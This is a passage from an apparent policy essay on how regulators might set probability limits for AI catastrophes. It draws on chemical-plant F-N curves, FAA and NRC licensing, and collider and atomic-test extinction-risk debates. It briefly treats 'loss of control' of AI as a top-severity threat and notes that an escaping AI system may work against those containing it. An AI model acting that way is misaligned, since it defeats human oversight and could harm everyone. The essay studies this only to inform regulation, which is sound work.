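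An old Hong Kong government text, *The Environment*, calls the interim guideline a "risk aversion" approach because the acceptable frequency falls as the consequences rise. In the strict sense, though, a rule is averse to large accidents only where its limit line is steeper than −1, as the Dutch line is, or drops suddenly, as Hong Kong's does. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills 100 people has to be ten times rarer than one that kills ten, so the two have the same expected deaths.

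The case for a steeper line is that a large accident does harm beyond the deaths themselves. Gemeente Rotterdam says its reference value is meant to prevent social disruption. A town that loses 1,000 people in an afternoon may also lose its hospital staff, its employers and its trust in the authorities, while the same number of deaths spread across a country over a century would not have these effects.

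But under the Dutch limits, this aversion to large accidents can allow more expected deaths from small ones. Suppose a company can store a chemical at one site, where an accident would kill 100 neighbours, or at ten sites, where each accident would kill ten. The Dutch line allows the single site one accident in 10 million years, or 0.00001 expected deaths a year. It would allow each small site one in 100,000 years, but the stricter limit on individual risk lowers that to one in a million. The ten sites together could then cause 0.0001 expected deaths a year, ten times as many as the single site.

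Regulators can also count aversion to large accidents more than once without noticing. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that deciding whether a safety measure costs too much should take into account large numbers of people dying at once. HSE also puts a higher value on preventing a death if people have a strong aversion to the risk. If a British regulator also used a line with a slope steeper than −1, the same aversion would enter the decision at two or three points, and its total weight would be unclear.

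Counting extinction as ten times as bad as the deaths alone lowers its frequency limit tenfold under a slope of −1, as it does under an expected-harm cap. Under a slope of −2, the limit falls a hundredfold because the extra severity is squared along with the deaths.

In the two-threat example, steepening the slope from −1 to −2 makes the limit on loss of control 3,280 times stricter and lowers the permitted total from about 5,000 expected deaths a year to about 2,500. In deaths alone, that is a small gain from a limit that no developer could show it had met. A steeper slope would also tighten the rules for every epidemic larger than the one in the example, although humanity would recover from nearly all of them.

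If the concern is extinction, a sudden drop in the limit makes more sense than a steeper slope. HSE advises giving more weight to consequences when a hazard could affect future generations. A regulator could keep a slope of −1 up to the death toll from which it thinks humanity might not recover. If that toll were a billion, the limit there would be 2.5 in a million a year on the example's line. Above that toll, the limit could drop straight to one in a billion a year, as Hong Kong's does above 1,000 deaths. Expected deaths from loss of control would then be at most about eight a year, and the limits for ordinary epidemics would not change. The regulator would still have to decide where on the graph to put a loss of control that disempowers everyone but kills nobody.

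## Aviation and nuclear licensing: a separate limit for each class of severity

A regulator who sorts outcomes into severity classes can include a loss of control that kills nobody, because a severity class can be defined in words instead of numbers. Aircraft regulators already rate some failures by how much they add to the crew's workload, and they put any failure that would prevent a safe landing in the worst class.

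US aviation and nuclear regulators both require worse accidents to be rarer, but they control total risk differently. The FAA limits the probability of each possible failure separately and assumes there are not too many of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has endorsed a method in which reactor designers add up the risk from every accident they can foresee.

### Five classes of aircraft failure

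The manufacturer of a large aircraft must list the aircraft's "failure conditions", such as the loss of all hydraulic power, and rate each by its effect on the aircraft and on people. The FAA's guidance document *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024) gives a limit for each class, expressed as an average per flight hour. The manufacturer estimates how many times a failure will happen over the life of the whole fleet, divides by the hours the fleet will fly, and compares the result with the limit.

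| Class | Worst effect on people other than the flight crew | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

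Each limit is a hundredth of the one before, going from minor to catastrophic. The limits are approximate, and for the two worst classes the FAA may accept a calculated figure up to three times the limit.

The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and it treats several failures with a common cause as one. An AI regulator could copy this rule, which needs no probability estimate, more easily than the numerical limit. It could require that no single safeguard's failure be enough to cause a permanent loss of control, and an evaluator could check much of that by studying the design.

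The 2024 document replaced a version from 1988. The rule behind it, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), took effect on 26 September 2024. The rule added the hazardous class, which European regulators already had, and tightened the treatment of latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. For example, a broken backup does no harm until the main system also fails. One way to comply is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below one in 1,000. With this method, if a backup fails once in 100,000 hours, the airline has to check it at least every 100 hours. In an AI system, a misuse filter that silently stops working would be a latent failure.

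### Where one in a billion comes from

The catastrophic limit is a share of a larger budget. The FAA traces it to British regulators' work on Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. They reasoned as follows:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. Roughly a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems, so system failures should cause at most one severe accident in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour).
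3. Checking that total by analysing every hazard and adding up the probabilities proved onerous and somewhat impractical.
4. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total, or one in a billion.

The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it. The shares add up to the intended total only if the assumed 100 is about right. The table shows what happens if it isn't, for an imaginary fleet that flies 10 million hours a year with every condition exactly at its limit.

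| Catastrophic failure conditions | Total probability per flight hour | Accidents in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 in 100 million | One every five years |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | One a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | Ten a year |

With 1,000 conditions, all at their limits, system failures alone would cause severe accidents at the rate the British regulators had started with for all causes. The actual rate is probably lower, because many conditions will be well below their limits. Still, the FAA's main aim in 1982 was to stop the growing number of safety-critical systems from raising the chance of a catastrophe. A fixed limit for each condition cannot guarantee that, because each new condition adds to the total risk allowed.

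The FAA defends the numbers by saying that they are not accident-rate goals. It uses them alongside engineering judgement and the ban on single failures, and says that experience in service has shown the resulting level of safety to be acceptable.

AI developers have no such record. Suppose a regulator split the 0.1% yearly budget into 100 equal shares of 0.001%, one for each threat pathway. If there were 300 pathways, the limits would add up to 0.3%, and nobody has a good reason to expect any particular number of pathways. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system, unlike most engineered systems, can discover and exploit ways of failing that its designers did not know about.

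### Farmer's curve and the reactor target

In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, argued in *Reactor Safety and Siting* that engineers had no logical way to sort accidents into credible and incredible ones. He wanted them to estimate a frequency for every accident. He plotted frequency against the amount of radioactive iodine released and drew a limit line with a slope of about −1.5, so a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times rarer.

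American designers of reactors not cooled by ordinary water now have a similar graph. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, published the method as NEI 18-04, and the NRC endorsed the next revision in Regulatory Guide 1.233, *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based Methodology* (2020). The designer first builds a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often each chain of failures happens and how much radiation escapes. The designer then plots each accident sequence as a point, with its yearly frequency on the vertical axis and the dose that a person at the edge of the site would receive over 30 days on the horizontal axis.

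The designer compares the points with a "frequency-consequence target". According to NEI (2019), the target is a line through these points:

| Frequency per plant per year | Dose on the target line (rem) | Frequency × dose (rem a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 | 0.0025 |
| 1 in 2 million | 750 | 0.000375 |

A rem is a unit of radiation dose. People receive about 1 rem from natural background radiation in a little over three years. A dose of 750 rem in a short time would kill most people without treatment. The 1 rem figure comes from the government's guide for protecting the public in an emergency, and the 25 rem figure comes from the dose limit for reactor design accidents.

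The last column falls as accidents become rarer, so the line allows less risk from large accidents than from small ones. Its slope is about −1.4 between 1 and 25 rem and about −1.6 from there to 750 rem, close to Farmer's. Older NRC guidance implied a milder slope of −1. *Modernization of Technical Requirements for Licensing of Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors*, a report from the project that developed the method, quotes a passage from that guidance saying that common and rare accidents should produce about the same level of risk.

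The target differs from an F-N criterion line in two ways. First, each point on an F-N curve covers all accidents of a given size or larger, whereas a point on the reactor graph covers one accident sequence. Second, designers use the target to find the accidents and equipment that matter most, not as a limit. The NRC stresses that a point above the line does not by itself make a reactor unacceptable.

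The method controls the total with three cumulative limits, which apply to all the accident sequences together:

- The total frequency of doses above 0.1 rem at the site boundary must not exceed one a year.
- The average risk of early death for people living within a mile of the site boundary must not exceed 5 in 10 million a year.
- The average risk of a fatal cancer for people within ten miles must not exceed 2 in a million a year.

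As Zamalloa-Chion notes, the two limits on deaths come from a policy that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the background risk its neighbours face. The NRC still uses background figures from the 1980s.

### One reactor accident under both tests

Suppose a pipe in a reactor breaks once in 1,000 years. The main cooling system then fails one time in 100, and the backup fails one time in ten. The whole sequence happens once in a million years and would expose someone at the site boundary to 300 rem.

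The target at 300 rem is about 2.1 in a million per year, so the sequence is at roughly half the target. The designer still has to treat it as "risk-significant", a label that applies to any sequence that reaches 1% of the target and exceeds a very small dose. The designer has to use high estimates for this check, and if the high estimate of the frequency were three times the average, the sequence would be above the target. The equipment that prevents the accident would then get extra scrutiny.

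Comparing the sequence with the cumulative limits also requires an estimate of how likely the accident is to kill someone nearby. If the accident would give the average person within a mile a 10% chance of early death, the sequence adds 1 in 10 million a year to that person's risk, a fifth of the early-death limit. If it would give the average person within ten miles a 1% chance of a fatal cancer, the sequence uses half a percent of the cancer limit. It would use a negligible share of the limit on doses above 0.1 rem.

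If the reactor had six such sequences, each starting with a different fault and each at half the target, together they would give the average neighbour a 6 in 10 million yearly risk of early death, a fifth over the limit. But an aircraft with six failure conditions, each at half the catastrophic limit, would pass.

A designer might also try to make a sequence look safer by describing it as ten slightly different sequences, each a tenth as frequent. NEI makes this harder by grouping sequences with similar causes and outcomes and adding up their frequencies. The cumulative limits do not depend on the grouping.

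### The status of Part 53

The NRC has since finished Part 53, a broader rule for licensing new reactors. The commissioners voted for it in March 2026 after nearly six years of work, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. It took effect on 29 April 2026, as Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* reports.

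Part 53 is optional. It leaves in place the two older licensing routes, Parts 50 and 52, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains. The NRC wrote its 2020 guide for those older routes. The new rule is "risk-informed", meaning that regulators consider both the likelihood and the consequences of an accident. The guide's cumulative limits were never binding in themselves, because an applicant may propose another method if it supports the same safety findings.

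### Assuming the total or computing it

The aviation method takes much less work. A manufacturer can assess the hydraulics without waiting for an analysis of the electronics, and an evaluator can check one failure condition at a time. But a manufacturer who finds 300 catastrophic conditions has no overall limit to compare their combined risk with. The nuclear method sets such a limit, which lets a designer accept more risk from one accident in return for less from another. The limit covers the whole plant, so an operator with several reactors there cannot claim a separate allowance for each.

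Both methods can miss an accident that nobody thought of. A reactor designer adds up only the accident sequences in the model. The assessment for Hong Kong's airport fuel depot similarly left out the sudden loss of a full tank.

The nuclear total also needs a common unit of harm, which for the limits on deaths is one person's chance of dying. If a regulator applied the early-death limit to everybody on Earth instead of a reactor's neighbours, it would allow 5 in 10 million × 8.2 billion = 4,100 expected deaths a year. This expected-harm cap is a little looser than the 2,500 in the earlier rocket-launch example, and loss of control would dominate it in the same way.

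An AI regulator could combine the two methods by setting one limit for each severity class and requiring the developer to add up the risk from every pathway in that class. The regulator would then not need to assume a number of pathways or set an exchange rate between classes.

### Tiers in the two-threat example

Suppose the regulator puts the epidemic in one severity tier, with a 0.1% yearly limit, and loss of control in the next tier up. With aviation's hundredfold step, the limit for loss of control is 0.001% a year, or 10⁻⁵. (If the overall total must stay at 0.1%, the epidemic's share falls slightly, to 0.099%.)

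This is far better than the probability-only budget, which allowed up to 8.2 million expected deaths a year. But a 10⁻⁵ chance of losing control still means 82,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 2,500 for the epidemic. Setting the limit for losing control 100 times lower than the limit for the epidemic in effect treats the death of everyone on Earth as 100 times as bad as the epidemic, or as bad as 250 million deaths.

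The limit is also less strict than it sounds. At one in a billion per hour, an aircraft that flew nonstop for a year (8,760 hours) would have about a 0.9 in 100,000 chance of a given catastrophic failure condition. The regulator would be accepting roughly the same yearly chance of losing control of AI as the FAA accepts for one such condition in one aircraft.

| Step between the tiers | Yearly limit on loss of control | Expected deaths a year from loss of control |
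|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 |
| 3,280 | 3 in 10 million | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 820 |

The last row shows what happens if the regulator keeps the hundredfold step but adds a tier between the two threats, perhaps for disasters that kill hundreds of millions. The limit on loss of control would become 100 times stricter, even though neither threat belongs to the new tier. The number of tiers therefore matters as much as the size of the step.

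Nothing in engineering determines the right step. Zamalloa-Chion lists the limits used in several fields, and the steps vary a good deal:

- American building standards allow a hospital about a sixth of the yearly chance of gradual, local failure that they allow a house.
- An international standard for cars allows a failure of all the wheel brakes a tenth as often as a failure of the headlights.
- Nuclear regulators set one limit for damage to the reactor core and a lower one for a large release of radiation. The second is ten times lower in Japan, about 20 times lower in Finland and 100 times lower in Russia.

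Sources differ on how much stricter the US limit is for a large release than for core damage. Zamalloa-Chion gives a factor of ten, while Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, give a factor of a hundred, possibly because regulators have used more than one definition of a large release. The factor reflects how much worse a regulator considers a large release than core damage. Someone with the authority to make that judgement should make it openly. Behrens and Özcan find that government agencies commonly do so in other high-risk industries, whereas AI companies mostly set their own rules.

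The aviation numbers are also an awkward model for AI because the FAA offers them only for "statistically controllable" hazards. It considers it infeasible to put a probability on mistakes by pilots or mechanics, and its definition of external events leaves out sabotage. Someone has to start an engineered epidemic on purpose, and an AI system that escapes control may be working against the people trying to contain it. A regulator can still set tiers for such threats, but it can't expect developers to calculate the probabilities the way engineers do for a hydraulic pump.

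### Everything depends on the class

Tiers only require classifying each threat, so nobody has to decide whether an epidemic would kill 2 million people or 5 million. The regulator could define the top tier as any permanent loss of human control, whether or not people die.

When each class of severity has its own limit, putting a failure in the wrong class can make its limit far too loose. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of flight-control software on the 737 MAX as "major" in normal flight. The limit for a major failure is 10,000 times looser than the limit for a catastrophic one. The software played a part in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. AI developers would have a similar reason to prefer the lower class, so someone else should review the classification before anyone estimates a probability.

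Limits also jump at the boundary between classes, as Hong Kong's does at 1,000 deaths. Aviation rules allow a failure that kills one passenger to be a hundred times as likely as one that kills two. If the boundary between the two AI tiers were at 1 billion deaths, raising an epidemic's estimated toll from 990 million to 1.01 billion would cut the permitted expected deaths from 990,000 a year to 10,100.

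The nuclear method partly addresses uncertainty about which category an accident belongs in. It sorts accident sequences into categories by frequency, and when the uncertainty in a sequence's frequency crosses a boundary, the designer has to assess the sequence in both categories. AI developers could similarly be required to meet the stricter limit for any epidemic that might plausibly belong in the top severity tier.

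Each class has one limit, which ignores differences in severity within the class. The FAA's limit is the same for a failure that kills two people as for one that kills 500. If the top tier for AI threats began at 1 million deaths, like the one in Saeri and colleagues' survey, tiers would be no better than the probability-only budget.

### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Clymer and colleagues borrowed a risk matrix from aviation. The best-known criticism of such matrices is Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of risks. They often give very different risks the same rating, and sometimes they rate the smaller risk higher.

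The aviation classes can produce both errors. Suppose one failure condition has a probability of 5 in a billion per flight hour and would kill two people. Another has a probability of one in a billion and would kill 300. The first exceeds the limit for catastrophic failures and the second meets it, although the second causes 30 times as many expected deaths.

Cox found that risk matrices do worst when severe risks tend to be rare and mild ones common. They can then be "worse than useless", leading to poorer decisions than choosing at random. This is a concern for AI because a regulator who sets stricter limits for worse threats is trying to create that pattern.

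Matrices still have defenders. Even Cox did not conclude that everyone should abandon them, and he set out conditions under which a matrix reliably separates the largest risks from the smallest. E. S. Levine's *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012) recommends logarithmic scales, on which each class covers a range that is a fixed multiple of the one below. Nijs Jan Duijm's *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (2015) suggests replacing the boxes with a continuous graph in some situations, which would return a regulator to something like Farmer's curve.

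Another defence of broad classes is that the evidence is poor, but that doesn't justify broad classes in the rule itself. Wisakanto and colleagues ask people who assess AI systems to choose bands of likelihood and severity, for example one order of magnitude wide, because the data do not support anything more precise. That seems right for the estimates. A regulator can still use narrow classes in the rule and let a developer report that a threat might fall in any of three.

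Levine's suggestion works well in the two-threat example. Suppose each tier covers a tenfold range of deaths and has a limit one-tenth that of the tier below.

| Deaths | Yearly limit | Most expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million to 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| More than 1 billion | 1 in a million | 8,200 |

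No tier can now contribute much more than another, and the total cannot exceed 38,200 expected deaths a year, however the developer divides the risk. The jump at each boundary shrinks from a hundredfold to tenfold, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the probabilities. The regulator can still name a permanent loss of control without deaths as a top-tier outcome.

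## Atmospheric ignition and particle colliders: limits on the chance of ending humanity

Tenfold severity tiers would let a developer run a one in a million yearly chance of killing everyone on Earth. Regulators of rockets, chemical plants, aircraft and reactors offer no direct precedent for that number, because no accident they plan for would end humanity. Physics has closer precedents. Before the first atomic bomb test, and again before two particle colliders started up, scientists had to judge whether an experiment might destroy all life, and some stated or implied how large a chance they would accept.

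### Compton's three in a million

The scientists who designed the atomic bomb worried that its heat might fuse light atoms in the air or the oceans and start a reaction that would spread around the planet. According to Nautilus, Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. In 1959 Compton discussed it with the novelist Pearl Buck, who published the interview in *American Weekly*. By her account, he had decided to stop the tests if the chance of global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower.

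The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent gives the atmospheric ignition figure as three in a million in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which means about 25,000 expected deaths with today's population. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) put it at "slightly less" than one in three million, or about 2,700 expected deaths. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives three in 100,000, or about 246,000 expected deaths.

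Kent doubts that any calculation produced such a number. The Los Alamos analysis, by Emil Konopinski and colleagues, gave physical reasons why the reaction could not spread but did not estimate a probability. It left only a "distant probability" that the reaction might behave in a more complicated way. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had done much of the theoretical work, about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

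But Compton never corrected Buck's article, so Kent infers that he did give the figure of three in a million, and that he regarded roughly this risk as the most he could accept. Even so, the figure is one man's recollection, 14 years later, of a single wartime test. Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending mankind, which is hard to reconcile with accepting a risk of three in a million.

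### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. That July, *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader who asked whether the collider might make a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible but mentioned another danger, which he called "speculative but quite respectable". The collisions might produce strangelets, small lumps of a hypothetical kind of matter. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it would attract ordinary nuclei, convert them into the same kind of matter, and keep growing until it had consumed the planet.

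Questions about RHIC's safety then spread through the media, and Brookhaven's director asked four scientists, including Wilczek, for a report. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" every proposed disaster. The panel also cited the Moon's survival after 4.5 billion years of cosmic-ray bombardment. If such collisions readily made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist.

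Dar, De Rújula and Heinz made a similar argument about stars in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*. Strangelets made in space would eventually end up inside new stars and destroy them, so the observed rate of exploding stars limits how often this can happen. They concluded that, "beyond reasonable doubt", RHIC was no danger to the planet.

Evidence such as the Moon's survival sets only an upper bound on a risk. The actual risk could be exactly zero, as Kent says it is if current theory is right, or any value too small for the Moon's survival to rule out.

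### Kent's expected deaths

Kent multiplied each group's bounds by a world population of 6 billion.

| Bound on the chance of catastrophe | Over RHIC's planned ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven panel, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar's group, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven panel, intermediate assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
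| Dar's group, if the destruction took up to a billion years | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven panel, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Kent thought it clear that the government would not have approved RHIC if everyone had known that it would kill exactly 120 members of the public. If society is at least as averse to one vast disaster as to the same number of separate deaths, a risk at the level of the main bound is at least as unacceptable as those 120 certain deaths. Kent argued only that these bounds could not show by themselves that the collider was safe, not that it was dangerous.

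Physicists had suggested that their upper bounds on the risk showed RHIC was safe. Dar's group wrote that, given its main bound of two in a billion a year, it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. At that annual risk, running it for so long would carry a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The first version of the Brookhaven report described a bound of one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", although it would allow 600,000 expected deaths.

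Kent suggests how such careful people may have made this mistake. If a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's survival would be almost impossible. But if the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made about one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. After Kent's criticism, the panel removed the reassuring phrases and said that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent knows of no effort by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again on the basis of the revised report.

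Anyone who offers a bound as sufficient reassurance has to accept the worst risk it permits, and multiplying the bound by the world's population is a reasonable way to see how bad that risk is. Álvaro De Rújula, who led a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd". He would be right if the result were a forecast, since nobody expected 120 deaths.

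### A limit of one in a quadrillion

To set a limit on extinction risk, Kent started from British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the yearly risk of serious harm from a disposal site until it was below one in a million. An accident there would typically kill fewer than ten people. Killing 6 billion people is 1.2 billion times as bad as killing five, so a consistent policy would require it to be at least 1.2 billion times less likely. That gives a limit of roughly one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) a year, and Kent argued that the limit should be far lower.

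He also counted future lives. If 10 billion people were alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lived for 100 years, 10¹⁷ people would live. Losing them all would be 10 million times as bad as losing the present population, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year.

The limit on the chance of ending humanity depends heavily on the starting rule. HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people, extended along a slope of −1, gives a limit of about 1.2 in a trillion for an accident that kills everyone alive. That is roughly 1,200 times looser than Kent's figure before he counts future generations. Both figures start from rules set by British safety bodies, which did not intend them for accidents that large.

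Kent partly accepts the objection that his calculation leaves out the benefits of research, but points out that a benefit can justify a risk without making it negligible. He answers the complaint that such strict limits would halt progress by saying that someone should first show which activities the limits would stop.

Kent is most critical of the "asteroid test", which people at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed. Under this test, an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, which is between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year. Kent objects that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that everyone dies eventually. His objection seems right when the test is used to justify a risk, but the asteroid rate is still a useful comparison. Loss of control has no natural equivalent, but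 extinction does, and a limit of one in a billion a year for AI would mean about eight expected deaths a year.

His practical advice is easier to accept than any of his numbers. He wants people to agree on a risk limit before anyone proposes an experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in the result.

### Posner's price on extinction

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, estimated the expected cost of the same disaster in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, or $100,000 for each person then alive, and supposed that a collider had a one in 10 million chance of causing it each year. The expected cost is $60 million a year, which the collider's supporters would have to weigh against the value of its discoveries. Posner also wanted a federal board that could forbid experiments that posed too great a risk to human survival.

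The price per life was deliberately low. American agencies typically valued preventing one death at several million dollars. At $6 million per death, the expected cost would be $3.6 billion a year, and hardly any experiment in basic physics would pass a cost-benefit test.

Physicists mostly objected to the probability rather than the arithmetic, because they thought theory ruled out the danger and the figure of one in 10 million was made up. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), a nuclear physicist's history of these scares, concluded that better communication between scientists and the public would calm unreasonable fears and leave more attention for serious threats. That may be true, but it doesn't give a regulator a number to use in Posner's calculation.

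### One in a million for everybody at once

A one in a million yearly chance of ending humanity just about meets HSE's standard of a broadly acceptable risk to each person alive. It also means 8.2 billion × 0.000001 = 8,200 expected deaths a year.

Suppose instead that each of the 8.2 billion people faced a separate one in a million risk of dying each year. About 8,200 people would die every year, and the rest would survive. With the shared risk, there is a one in a million chance each year that everyone dies, or about one in 10,000 over a century. As with the village beside a plant, a limit on individual risk doesn't distinguish these cases, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both.

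In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses the same multiplication to argue for safety work. He writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. Like the 8,200, his figure counts only people alive now.

### Why extinction might be worse than its deaths

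In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the 99% war and the war that kills everyone was very much greater, because the survivors could rebuild and civilisation might last for a billion years.

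An expected-harm rule that counts only deaths can't capture how much worse extinction is than a war that kills 99% of people. With 8.2 billion people alive, the last 1% is 82 million deaths, so the rule treats extinction as about 1% worse.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned Parfit's judgement into a rule of thumb he calls "maxipok". The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe, which is either extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, mocks a similar phrase by asking which outcomes could be as bad as extinction. Under Bostrom's definition, one candidate is a permanent loss of control that kills nobody.

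Maxipok is a probability-only budget with a very high severity floor. Under this rule, it would not matter how a developer divided its risk between two ways of permanently losing control, which is sensible. But the 2.5 million deaths in the epidemic would count only if they made an existential catastrophe more likely. Bostrom does not offer the rule as an absolute principle, and a regulator could not use it alone, since most of the harm people suffer falls below the floor.

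### Reasons to give future people less weight

On a person-affecting view of ethics, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. People who never exist can't lose anything, so extinction is no worse than the harm to everyone alive when it happens. The best-known problem with this view also comes from Parfit. Large policies change who meets whom, and so who is born. If a policy ruins the climate in 200 years, the people who suffer would not have existed without it, so the view implausibly implies that the policy does them no wrong.

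Economists often discount future benefits. At 3% a year, a benefit in a century counts about a nineteenth as much as one today. This is reasonable for money, which people can invest, but more controversial for lives. Kent sees no good reason to favour a stranger alive today over a stranger in the future, and notes that the radiation board promised in its guidelines to protect future people at least as well as those now alive. A much lower rate can account for the chance that there will be no future people. The British government's Stern Review of climate change used 0.1% a year for that purpose.

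The table applies these views to the earlier cap of 2,500 expected deaths a year, assuming a constant population of 8.2 billion and 100-year lifespans.

| View of future people | How bad extinction is, relative to present deaths alone | Highest yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| They don't count | 1 | 3 in 10 million |
| Discounted at 3% a year | 1.3 | 2.3 in 10 million |
| Discounted at 0.1% a year | 11 | 3 in 100 million |
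| Counted in full for a billion years | 10 million | 3 in 100 trillion |

We can set a limit on the chance of ending humanity well below the epidemic's 0.1% without settling how much the future matters. Even on the view that gives the future the least weight, ending humanity is 3,280 times as severe as the epidemic.

A different objection to counting all future lives is that the argument then relies on multiplying a tiny probability by vast stakes, which many people distrust. Bostrom, for example, calculated that if the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades his victim to hand over a wallet by promising an enormous but very unlikely reward.

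*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to dismiss the warnings, but it is less useful to a regulator who has adopted Kent's limit of 10⁻²². That regulator would have to decide what people may build by whether the chance of disaster is 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻²⁴, and no one can tell those apart.

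### Flawed arguments and the lowest risk anyone can show

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained why. When a report says that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, it gives the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall chance is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

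Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance of both is then one in a million, so the overall chance is about 1,000 times the report's one in a billion. Lowering that one in a billion would hardly change the total.

Serious flaws in scientific papers are not that rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. The strangelet argument by Dar's group needed about 30 steps, so if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. That chance would be far larger than the risk the group estimated, which was two in a billion per year.

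The RHIC safety case had a flaw. In 2005 Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that planet-destroying disasters are rare. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year, but by then the collider had been running for five years under the flawed safety case.

The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the decay of lithium-7. Nielsen's talk on superintelligence, *Which Future?* (2026), opens with this failure.

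Ord and colleagues then considered CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which was about to start. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of the collider destroying the Earth had to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one such safety argument in 10,000 were seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit, and nobody had argued that it was. They said that the existing safety report was not enough to justify going ahead.

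They did admire how physicists had built the case. Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave no probability but stacked three arguments about black holes:

- Any black hole the collider made should evaporate almost at once.
- If it didn't evaporate, it should keep its electric charge, and charged black holes from cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth and done their damage.
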